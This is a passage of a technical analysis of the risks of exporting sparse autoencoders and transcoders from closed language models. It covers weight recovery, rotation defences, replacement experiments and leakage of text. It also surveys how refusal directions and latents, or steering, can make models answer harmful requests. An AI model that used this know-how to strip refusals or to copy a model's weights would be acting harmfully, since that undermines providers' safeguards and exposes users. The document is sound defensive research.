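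These calculations need the model's token matrices, which an outsider does not have. A final layer recovered by Carlini and colleagues' method would not be enough by itself, because the unknown matrix G puts it in different coordinates from the dictionary.

A dictionary also depends on the random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of latents reappeared with a different seed in SAEs with 131,000 latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latents that reappear account for most of the reconstruction. The others differ individually from run to run but reflect reproducible low-dimensional subspaces. An attacker with several dictionaries for the same layer could probably compare them to separate the effects of the model from those of the seed.

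Theory gives another reason why latents may not match the model's features. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified SAE is guaranteed to recover all the features only if they are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. With strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, they produce the activation (0.5, 0.2). An optimal SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it shrinks the strongest feature to a fifth of its true value and misses the third. The dictionary's three directions are still correct, so someone who studies the dictionary file loses less information than someone who relies on the latents' values.

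### Transcoders and the neurons they imitate

A transcoder is a greater concern because it imitates a computation. Take an MLP with a width of two and two neurons:

MLP(x) = ReLU(x₁) × (2, 0) + ReLU(x₂) × (0, 3)

A transcoder with encoder rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and decoder directions (2, 0) and (0, 3) copies the layer exactly. So does one that changes the first latent's encoder row to (10, 0) and its decoder direction to (0.2, 0), because multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number doesn't change the layer's output. The order of the latents doesn't matter either. An attacker who recovers the neurons up to order and scale therefore has everything needed to run the layer.

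Whether training finds the neurons depends on the data and the sparsity penalty. Suppose x₁ and x₂ vary independently over positive and negative values, and a transcoder with two ReLU latents reaches zero error. The MLP's output changes slope along two lines, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. Each latent can change the slope along only one line, so one latent must change it along x₁ = 0 and the other along x₂ = 0. The outputs on either side of each line then determine the decoder directions, so the transcoder recovers both neurons up to scale.

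A sparsity penalty changes when the latents are active. If each active latent adds λ to the loss, activating the first latent lowers the loss only when it reduces the squared error by more than λ. The reduction is (2x₁)², so with λ = 0.04 the latent should stay off whenever x₁ is below 0.1. It still has the neuron's directions but is active less often.

Repetitive data can cause a worse mismatch. Suppose the text produces only the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), in equal numbers. Copying the neurons takes an average of 1.33 active latents per token. The following transcoder has no error either, and it uses one latent per token:

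| Encoder row | Threshold | Decoder direction | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | (1, 1.5) | (1, 1) |

This version has a lower sparsity penalty, although none of its encoder rows matches a neuron. On the new input (2, 1), the MLP returns (4, 3) and the transcoder returns (5, 4.5).

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) found the same effect in transcoders trained on a toy layer that computes absolute values with two ReLU neurons per coordinate. By default, the transcoders recovered the neurons. When one input made up 5% of the data, the transcoders developed a latent specific to it, and the latents for the coordinates involved matched their neurons less closely. More repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty both made this more likely.

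Olah could largely prevent it by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, which records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The note presents these results as very preliminary. If the method works on real models, it would make transcoders both more useful to researchers and closer copies of the provider's layer.

### How many neurons real transcoders recover

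*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. It compares the latents of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they imitate. A latent counted as matching a neuron if its encoder row and decoder direction both had a cosine similarity with that neuron's weights above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7.

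In late layers, matching latents accounted for more than half of all latent activity in most of the transcoders. Early layers usually had few matching latents. The median matching latent in one layer of Gemma 3 4B was active about a third as often as its neuron, which is what a sparsity penalty should cause.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also counted how many of that layer's neurons had at least one matching latent. The share was 78% with 32,000 latents and 93% with 256,000, and it rose no further with a million. So a wide transcoder for a late layer contains a recognisable version of nearly every neuron.

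Without the weights, an outsider could guess which latents are matches but could not check. Matching latents tend to reappear when training starts from a different random seed. In a transcoder with 32,000 latents, about 7,600 of the 9,800 that reappeared were matches. With a million latents, only 10,500 of the 22,000 that reappeared were matches, so the test is less reliable for wide transcoders. Matching latents are also more than ten times as active as the others on average. Nobody has tried to identify matches this way on a closed model.

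Even a correct match only approximates the neuron's weights. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.7 share only about half of their squared length. Current models also use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, W_up and W_gate. Latents match the sum or the difference of the two, depending on the sign of the neuron's output. An attacker with a latent for each sign would know roughly which plane contains both sets, but could not separate them without the correct scales.

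Transcoders also leave out much of the model, because they imitate only the MLPs. In Llama-3.1 8B, the MLPs hold about 70% of the weights, and the attention layers and token embedding tables hold the rest. Experiments are needed to show how well a model runs with transcoders in place of its MLPs.

### What the skip matrix reveals

In a skip transcoder, the matrix W_skip captures the linear part of the layer's behavior. In the toy MLP above, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The first neuron's output then has slope 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its best straight-line fit has slope 1. The second neuron's best fit has slope 1.5. With no latents, W_skip would have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1.5).

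The same reasoning extends to larger layers. If the inputs are normally distributed, the best linear fit to a layer of ReLU neurons is

W_skip = Σ p_i w_i r_iᵀ

where r_i and w_i are the input and output weights of neuron i, and p_i is the share of tokens on which it is active. The matrix blends all the neurons into one sum, and many different sets of neurons would give the same total. For Llama-3.1 8B, it would have 16.8 million numbers, less than a tenth as many as the MLP has weights. By itself, then, W_skip reveals the layer's average behaviour but not its individual neurons.

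With latents added, a skip transcoder can represent the first neuron by putting 2x₁ into W_skip and correcting it with a latent that is active only when x₁ is negative, because ReLU(x₁) = x₁ + ReLU(−x₁). If the neuron is active on 90% of tokens, this latent is active on only 10%, so the sparsity penalty favours this arrangement. The latent's encoder row is the neuron's input weights with the signs reversed. An attacker would therefore have to look for reversed directions too, but the file still contains the complete function. A provider could withhold W_skip, but then the remaining latents would correct a linear part that the researcher doesn't have.

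### Limits on the exported file

Narrowing the dictionary helps limit what it reveals about the weights only if it becomes very narrow. The layer of Gemma 3 4B that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested has about 10,000 neurons, and a transcoder with 32,000 latents already matched most of them. A transcoder with 1,000 latents could match at most a tenth of them if each latent matches one neuron, but it would be a poor research tool.

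Storing the numbers less precisely shrinks the file without hiding much about the directions. At the extreme, the provider would keep only the sign of each number. For a vector with normally distributed entries, the rounded version has a cosine similarity to the original of √(2/π), or about 0.80. Rounding would lower a similarity of 0.9 between a latent and a neuron to about 0.72, but the match would still be obvious because unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have similarities of only about 0.016. The full suite of 128k dictionaries for Llama-3.1 8B would shrink from 64 GiB to 4 GiB, which is still over a quarter of the size of the weights.

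A more elegant idea is to rotate the dictionary by a secret matrix Q before exporting it. Q is a rotation, so QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and for any two directions a and b

(Qa)·(Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = a·b

All lengths and angles within the dictionary therefore stay the same. For example, a rotation that turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8) changes the toy MLP's decoder directions from (2, 0) and (0, 3) to (1.2, 1.6) and (−2.4, 1.8). Their lengths are unchanged and they are still perpendicular, but the first direction's cosine similarity with the neuron it copies falls from 1 to 0.6. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation would reduce that similarity to nearly zero.

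Researchers could still use the rotated file to look for clusters of similar latents, or to repeat analyses like *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), which studied the geometry of 40 published SAEs using only their decoders. If the provider used the same Q for every layer and adjusted for the model's normalisation, researchers could also calculate the connections between transcoder latents, using the method Dunefsky and colleagues introduced. For new text, the provider would apply Q to the activations or run the encoder itself.

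However, a rotated file is just as useful for building a copy. Carlini and colleagues prove that a transformer's whole residual stream can be rotated, and its weights adjusted to compensate, without changing its outputs. (With one common type of normalisation, the rotation must leave a particular direction in place.) A rotated suite of transcoders therefore fits a rotated model that works just as well as the original. Rotation mainly stops an attacker from combining the file with information in the original coordinates, such as a leaked fragment of the weights.

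Even that protection could fail, because an attacker who has about d independent vectors in both sets of coordinates could solve for Q. Using a different rotation for each file might not stop someone from combining two dictionaries for the same layer, because latents with the same top examples probably have similar directions and could serve as matching pairs. Separate rotations would also destroy the connections between layers that researchers want to measure.

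The last layer is also exposed through the model's output probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that a model's full next-token probabilities determine its final hidden state up to a d-by-d matrix. An attacker who had these probabilities for several thousand texts, and the latents that an encoding service returned for the same texts, could estimate how the rotated directions affect each token's logit. The attacker could then read the last-layer latents as lists of tokens without finding Q. No one has published a test of this attack, and it would require more access to log-probabilities than major providers now offer.

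Publishing only a table of the latents' lengths and the angles between them would be no safer than publishing rotated directions. Such a table determines the directions up to a rotation or reflection, so anyone could reconstruct an equivalent set. A provider that wants to reveal less would have to answer only specific questions about the dictionary and limit their number.

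## Experiments on how much of the model's ability a dictionary carries

A transcoder that resembles the provider's neurons is worth stealing only if it can perform the same computation. To test this, researchers replace an activation or an MLP's output with the dictionary's reconstruction, then run the model's remaining layers. The worse the model's predictions get, the less of the computation the dictionary has captured.

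### Measuring the damage

The usual measure is added loss, the amount by which inserting a dictionary raises the language model's loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the added loss is 0.13, the model typically gives the right token a probability about 12% lower than before. Some studies instead count how often the model's top choice for the next token stays the same.

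An added loss of 0.13 is hard to interpret on its own. An older method compares it with the loss added by setting the activation to zero, but Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that this makes poor dictionaries look good. If a model's loss is 2.00 normally, 12.00 with zeros and 2.18 with a dictionary, the dictionary scores 98.2%, mainly because setting the activation to zero adds so much loss. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, asked instead how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the dictionary.

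In 2024, OpenAI researchers applied this measure to GPT-4, then the company's leading model. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way up the model. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. On the older scale, the SAE scored 98.2%.

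The two scores differ so much partly because loss falls slowly late in training. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give several points on the training curve of a small language model with 67 million parameters:

| Loss | Share of pretraining compute needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| 2.71 (fully trained) | 100% |
| 2.72 | 82% |
| 2.84 | 27% |
| 2.94 | 12% |
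| 3.02 | 8% |

An added loss of 0.13 cancels the benefit of nearly three-quarters of the training. The measure is therefore strict, but 10% of the compute does not mean 10% of the ability. Bushnaq and colleagues knew of no study besides Gao and colleagues' that had reported this measure for a dictionary, so there seems to be no comparable figure for the closed models of 2026. Larger models may do worse with a dictionary of a given size, because Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

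The GPT-4 result is also little evidence of how much a thief would gain from the SAE. The 10% figure measures how much the SAE lost when GPT-4's own lower layers computed the activation and its own upper layers turned the reconstruction into a prediction. A perfect residual-stream SAE would return its input exactly and add no loss, but a thief could get the same result from a program that copies its input.

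### Replacing the MLPs

Transcoders are a better test because they replace part of the model's computation. Dunefsky and colleagues found in 2024 that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on open models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Paulo and colleagues' skip transcoders later damaged the model's performance even less. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections also improved reconstruction for both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the Gemma 3 models.

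Reconstruction error alone is a poor guide to how much of the model's ability a dictionary carries. In McDougall and colleagues' evaluation, SAEs on the residual stream added more loss than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, though all three left a similar share of the variance unexplained. A likely reason is that the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, while an MLP's output is only one addition to it.

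Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in their 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and left attention unchanged. With 10 million latents, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Smaller cross-layer transcoders and separate transcoders for each layer matched less often. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives about 50% as the match rate for full replacement.

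Ameisen and colleagues measured this rate of agreement only on prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. It isn't an overall rate, because it excludes tokens that the original model gets wrong and easy tokens, on which the two models would probably agree more often.

They also built a version that matches the original model exactly by adding a correction for each reconstruction error and reusing the original's attention patterns. Researchers use this version to trace how the model reached an answer. It would not help a thief, because the corrections come from running the original model on the same prompt.

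The transcoder's similarity to the original layer seems to come mostly from the latents that copy neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of a Gemma 3 4B layer and its transcoder respond to small changes in input. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The latents that copy neurons gave the same score on their own, while the others together scored about 0.05.

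They also compared the transcoders with a replacement built from the model's own neurons, which kept only the most active neurons for each token and adjusted the output with one trained matrix. This replacement matched the original model's predictions more closely than the transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves reconstruction without improving predictions. Before export, a provider could delete the latents that match neurons, but researchers would lose the part of the transcoder that best reflects the model.

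A single skill can depend on very few latents. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama-3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching latents in public transcoders. Removing those latents' contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The model therefore needs what these latents compute, but the experiment doesn't show that they are enough for addition without the rest of the model.

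### How errors accumulate across layers

When researchers replace several layers, each transcoder after the first receives an input that already contains errors. It adds its own error, and its latents may also respond wrongly because they never encountered such inputs in training. A simple model of this is

e_(ℓ+1) = g × e_ℓ + ε

where e_ℓ is the error entering layer ℓ, ε is the new error each layer adds, and g is how much a layer magnifies the error it receives. If g is 1 and ε is 1, the error after 17 layers is 17. If each layer magnifies the error by just 10%, it is about 40. Real errors point in different directions and partly cancel, so these figures are closer to a worst case.

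Bushnaq and colleagues measured the effect in their small model, which has four MLPs. They trained transcoders in three ways, all intended to preserve the model's final predictions. The last column gives the added loss when all four transcoders run together, so each receives the errors of the earlier ones.

| How they trained the transcoders | Added loss under training conditions | Added loss with all four running together |
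|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 for one layer | 0.56–0.99 |
| All four at once, each reading the original model's activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| All four at once, each reading activations that contain earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 0.32 at best |

If the added losses from separate layers simply summed, the total for four layers would be 0.52 to 0.76. The actual total was somewhat higher. The transcoders in the second row were almost useless without the original model's activations, since an added loss of 3 means the typical probability of the right token falls to a twentieth of its original value.

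A thief without the original model could run the transcoders only under the conditions in the last column. The best result there, 0.32, would put the small model's loss at about 3.03, a level it had reached after roughly 8% of its pretraining compute. Even that result depends on the original attention layers and token tables.

The third method works best because each transcoder learns to compensate for the errors of earlier ones. The same transcoders added 1.6 to 2.2 when given the original model's activations, so they had not simply learned what each MLP does. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. In two public ones, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the latents that wrote most to later layers were the least like neurons. They treat this as preliminary evidence that the connections to later layers do not reflect how the model works.

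A provider can therefore make a suite of transcoders much less useful as a substitute by training each layer separately. Researchers would lose little, because they don't want to study how one transcoder compensates for another's errors. But a large model has far more than four layers, and it is unknown how much ability a current frontier model would lose if transcoders replaced all its MLPs.

Replacement seems to degrade image models less. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Replacing all 12 MLPs for the tokens that represent image patches cut accuracy on one benchmark from 61.65% to 51.12%. Replacing only the last two layers had almost no effect, and errors built up most when replacement began in the early layers.

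The image generator FLUX.1 schnell did better still. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of its MLPs with transcoders, without correcting for the transcoders' errors, and compared its images with the original model's on 512 prompts. The images were qualitatively the same, though not identical. This may not hold for text, because FLUX produced each image in four steps, while a language model may write thousands of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it.

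### What a thief would still lack

All of these replacement models kept the original attention layers. Only attention moves information between tokens, so without it even a stack of perfect transcoders could predict the next token only from the current one. After "the capital of France is", its prediction would depend only on "is".

The thief would also need the table of token vectors and the output layer. In Llama-3.1 8B, each of these has about 0.5 billion weights, and the attention layers have about 1.3 billion. Major providers have blocked the attack that Carlini and colleagues used on output layers.

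Taking these parts from an open model would not work directly, because even models with the same width use different directions for the same concepts. The open model's attention layers would not process the transcoders' outputs correctly. The thief would have to train new attention layers and token tables to work with the stolen transcoders. Nobody seems to have measured how much less computation this would take than training a whole model.

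Some newer interpretability tools do contain the attention weights. Bushnaq and colleagues mainly study a method that splits a model's weight matrices into thousands of simple pieces, each the product of two vectors. The pieces from their small model add up to a close approximation of all 24 attention and MLP matrices. With every piece switched on, the loss was 2.72, only 0.01 above the original's. A provider that exported a file of these pieces would reveal nearly everything except the token tables, so it should protect the file as carefully as the weights.

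### Training a student model from a dictionary

A thief might use a dictionary to help with distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model, usually from the teacher's answers. The thief could use a stolen transcoder to set the starting values of the student's MLPs. If the provider also ran an encoding service, the student could learn to predict which latents are active on each token, which would give it more detailed guidance than the text alone.

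No public experiment seems to measure this threat. The closest is *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), which used SAEs to estimate how wide a student must be but did not train a student from those SAEs. Its method counts a teacher's features and estimates how often each is active and how much it matters. For the open model Pythia-410M, whose width is 1,024, it gives a minimum student width of between 1,065 and 1,186, depending on the layer. A narrower student would have to drop some features, but many are so unimportant that losing 25,000 of them would do little harm. A thief could use a dictionary in the same way to choose a student's width, which would save some trial and error but would not transfer any skills to the student.

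Researchers could easily run a direct test on an open model. They would train two students on the same text and the same teacher answers, give only one of them the dictionary, and compare how much compute each needs to reach a given loss. The difference in compute would be the dictionary's value to a thief. Both students need the teacher's answers because anyone with ordinary access to a closed model can already collect them, subject to the provider's limits.

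### How much of a dictionary comes from the model

A dictionary's contents depend partly on its random initialization, which is why many of the latents in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs did not reappear with a different seed. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders, the share that reappeared fell from 30% with 32,000 latents to 2% with a million. That 2% still accounted for 14% of all latent activity.

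Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked how far the latents had moved from their random starting directions. In TopK transcoders, the latents that matched neurons typically ended up nearly perpendicular to their starting directions. The other latents had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs, and many had hardly moved, so much of the file reflects the random seed rather than the model.

This makes the starting values worth protecting. A thief who had them could look for the latents that moved furthest, since these are the most likely to be copies of neurons. This search is less useful against JumpReLU transcoders, in which most active latents moved a long way whether or not they matched a neuron. But a researcher may want the starting values too, to check that a second run gives the same dictionary. One compromise is for the provider to keep the seed and do the check itself.

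A provider should also avoid initializing a transcoder's encoder rows as slightly altered copies of the neurons' input weights, because this puts approximate weights into the file from the start. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders learn faster with this initialization. In one test, it raised the share of latents that resembled a neuron from 11% to 92%. It may still suit the provider's internal work.

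Other latents mostly reflect the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The resulting latents scored about as interpretable in automatic tests as those from trained models. Even a random network gives different tokens different activations, so an SAE can find a direction for a particular word. An interpretable latent therefore may not reflect anything the model learned, and disclosing it may reveal little that is secret.

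Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues (2024), who found that SAE latents span similar spaces across different language models. This is weaker than claiming that the latents correspond one to one, because similar spaces can be divided into latents in different ways.

### Open models as partial substitutes

If models share many features, a list of a closed model's latents is less sensitive. A competitor learns little from a latent for French text or Python errors, because public dictionaries for open models already contain similar ones. The more sensitive information is the exact directions in the closed model, the strengths of the connections between latents, and any concepts that open models lack.

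Features that models share also reduce the need for access to a closed model, since a researcher could study them in an open one. Chlenski and colleagues tested how far this works with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The models agreed more on their answers than on which sentences those answers depended on. Across all pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for confidence in an answer and 0.45 for the effect of deleting a sentence. Part of this gap comes from models knowing the same facts. When questions were separated by their correct answer, the two figures were 0.50 and 0.43 for "true" and 0.41 and 0.43 for "false".

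Even so, the agreement of 0.45 between models is well below what was possible on this test, since repeating it on the same model gave at least 0.91. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement between models was only 0.17.

They also compared the internals of the open models. Attention patterns were very similar across models (median squared correlation 0.90) but barely predicted which sentences mattered. Deleting a sentence changed the models' final activations by similar amounts (0.84), but how closely those changes pointed towards one answer or the other was much less similar across models (0.20). Two models can therefore be similar on a common internal measure but use the prompt differently.

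A substitute model can still work well on some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o, a closed one. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question and 29% for guessing. On the remaining prompts, Qwen's predictions were right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where its predictions were reliable.

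Chlenski and colleagues did not compare SAE latents. They suggest that agreement between models might be low, because even two SAEs trained on the same model often disagree. Their results support using open models to form hypotheses about a closed model, but not to confirm or reject them.

Researchers can check a substitute this way only if the closed model returns log-probabilities, which Claude and GPT-5 do not. A provider could run the deletion test itself and return one correlation for each open model the researcher is considering. The correlations would show where an open model is a good enough substitute and reveal almost nothing about the closed model's weights.

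The provider could go further by comparing a dictionary trained on its own model with one trained on an open model. It would run the same text through both models and record which latents are active on the same tokens. It would have to match latents by activity because directions in different models aren't comparable. For each latent with a close match, the provider could simply name the open model's latent. The unmatched latents would need more careful review, but some would be artefacts of the random seed, so the provider should first check which ones reappear in a second training run.

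## Experiments on misuse of exported features and leakage of text

An exported dictionary could weaken the model's safeguards or reveal private text, even if it did not help anyone copy the model. Researchers have studied the risk to safeguards closely on open models, but there is little evidence on leaked text.

### Refusal directions and refusal latents

The refusal direction is the direction in which a chat model's activations consistently differ between requests it refuses and requests it answers. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that changing activations along this direction could make open models answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.

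Refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The refused requests included requests for hate speech, requests for help with crimes and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Removing the direction for one kind of refusal usually left most other refusals in place, but removing a component shared by all the kinds reversed 70% to 87% of refusals of harmful requests, depending on the model.

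Joad and colleagues also looked for refusal latents in public SAEs for Gemma and Llama models. They found a small set of latents shared by many kinds of refusal, and more specialised ones, such as for legal disclaimers. Vectors rebuilt from the refusal latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the refusal directions. An exported SAE for a chat model would therefore probably contain a good approximation of the model's refusal direction, spread over a few latents that the holder would have to identify. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues likewise found latents with a causal effect on refusal in two open chat models.

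Changing these latents has side effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) strengthened one refusal latent in Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, to try to make the model safer.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unchanged | Latent strengthened | Latent strengthened further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
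| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| Score on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83% | 70% | 36% |

The model never refused a benchmark question, so its scores fell because it gave more wrong answers. A provider cannot count on a similar loss of accuracy to deter someone who weakens refusal instead. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, weakened refusal in four open models and found that answer quality generally held up. Changing only 28% to 48% of the attention and MLP parts before a chosen layer produced 88% to 101% of the full effect.

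OpenAI has run similar experiments on one of its own closed models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studies why fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it malicious in general. The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o and found one latent that responded mostly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions less malicious.

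The same latent was useful as a warning sign because it became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the ordinary tests still found no misbehaviour at that level. Withholding every dangerous latent would therefore also withhold some of those most useful for safety research.

### What a direction is worth without write access

All these interventions change the activations while the model is running. Customers of a closed model cannot do that because the usual interfaces return log-probabilities at best, as Chlenski and colleagues point out. Someone who found a refusal direction in an exported dictionary would have no way to apply it. With stolen weights they could apply it, but they could also calculate it without the dictionary.

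| Access to the closed model | What the holder of a refusal direction could do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text interface | Nothing directly |
| Remote encoding service | See how strongly a prompt activates the refusal latents |
| Steering with latents the provider has selected | Change only those latents |
| Submitted code that can write to activations | Apply the direction |
| A copy of the weights | Apply the direction, or calculate it again |

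Anthropic's undated sign-up form for a "Beta Steering API" lets developers apply to steer a subset of Claude's internal features, for experiments only. Users must agree not to try to bypass Claude's ethical training, and Anthropic may monitor their use and revoke their access at any time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed NNsight to give remote users much broader access, letting them set activations to values they choose. A closed provider that adopted it would have to restrict users' ability to change activations as well as download them.

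Withholding refusal latents would not make steering safe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) covers six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering them towards behaviours unrelated to refusal raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others. In one model with 14 billion parameters, steering alone raised the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 42%. The main risk is therefore write access itself, whether or not the user knows the refusal direction. A provider that offers steering should test its safeguards with each latent it offers, and keep checking the model's answers with a separate classifier.

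An encoding service carries a smaller risk. A customer normally learns only whether the model refused a prompt, but the strength of the refusal latents could also show how close the model came to answering, which would help an attacker refine the prompt. The provider could return those latents only to approved researchers who study refusal.

A provider may also want to keep its live monitoring probes secret, because an attacker who knew exactly what a probe responds to could look for harmful requests that it misses.

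### Example passages

Text can leak from the provider by three routes: example passages for each latent, records of which latents were active on particular inputs, and possibly the dictionary's own parameters. Example passages are the most obvious leak because they are the text itself. If the provider exported the 20 passages that most strongly activate each latent, at 100 tokens each, a dictionary with 16k latents would come with up to 33 million tokens of text. Selecting passages by activation strength makes the leak worse, because the top examples for a latent that responds to passwords will contain passwords.

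Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, but avoided this problem by illustrating its latents with passages from open datasets of web text and chatbot conversations. A latent that responds only to something in the private corpus would have no good public example. A short description could replace the passages, but someone would have to check that it did not repeat a name or a secret from them.

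*Enabling independent research* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot of a stricter arrangement, though for user conversations and not latents. Three outside research groups each studied roughly 250,000 Claude conversations without reading any. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards, less than 5% of the total in each study. A provider could report on a latent in the same way, for example by giving the share of conversations about law in which the latent is active.

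The pilot also showed a drawback of hiding the text. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's real traffic, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Describing a latent from public chats could mislead researchers for the same reason.

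### Records of active latents

A list of active latents may be no less sensitive than a passage of text, and the best reason to think so comes from research on images. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) studied image-recognition networks that run partly on a user's device and partly on a server. In their main experiment, the device computed an activation of 8,192 numbers and sent the server only the largest 5%. An attacker at the server then trained a decoder to rebuild the image.

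Hoefler and colleagues separated the positions of the surviving numbers from their values to find out what revealed the image. They scored each rebuilt image by its structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical.

| What the attacker receives | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|
| The full activation | 0.559 |
| The largest 5%, with positions and values | 0.435 |
| Their positions only | 0.428 |
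| Their values, at random positions | 0.145 |
| Random positions only | 0.142 |

The last row is the baseline, because random positions reveal nothing about the image. The true positions alone revealed almost as much as the positions and values together, so rounding or hiding the values would have protected very little.

Leakage also fell much more slowly than the amount of data. The full activation takes up 16 KiB at 16 bits per number. The positions take up about 300 bytes, less than a fiftieth as much, but preserved about two-thirds of the similarity above the baseline. In a test on faces, the positions alone identified the right person out of 211 on the first guess 20.8% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. The decoder had not seen any of these people in training.

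These figures do not carry over directly to language. Positions in an image network partly record where things are in the picture, and the latents for a single token contain no equivalent information. The sparse code also consisted of the network's own neurons, not the latents of a trained dictionary.

Still, a language model's latents can carry more than enough information to identify the text. There are about 2^330 ways to choose 32 active latents out of 16,384, so the choice can carry up to 330 bits, while picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only 17. Many latents also respond to particular words, and anyone with their labels could read those words from the list of active latents.

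An attacker could train a decoder without a large collection of private text by sending their own text to an encoding service, collecting the latents it returned and training on the pairs. In the image study, a decoder trained on just 100 related images beat an attack that used only the network.

Leakage of text is a danger when a provider runs a dictionary over its users' conversations and exports the results for each token. The provider should protect those results as carefully as the conversations themselves, or export only totals over many users. Leakage doesn't matter when researchers send in their own text, because they learn nothing new about it.

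### Whether a dictionary memorises its training text

There seems to be no published test of whether passages can be recovered from an SAE's parameters. A 16k dictionary trained on 20 million activations of 4,096 numbers each has fewer than seven parameters per activation, which is too few for wholesale copying, but it could still store a few activations. In Olah's toy experiments, a single input that made up 5% of the data got its own latent. A notice or email signature that appears thousands of times in a private corpus might also get one. Removing duplicates before training would reduce this risk.

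Even then, the latent would hold only a direction. To recover text from it, an attacker would need some way to connect the closed model's activations to text, such as an encoding service.

*PrivacyScalpel* (Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues, 2025) examined leakage of text that the language model itself has memorised. The researchers fine-tuned two open models on emails from the energy company Enron, then prompted them to reveal people's email addresses. Suppressing SAE latents associated with such addresses cut the leakage rate from 5.15% to as low as zero. This suggests that some latents influence whether a model reveals private text, which is another reason to be careful about write access. It does not show that the SAE had stored any addresses, because they were in the models' weights.

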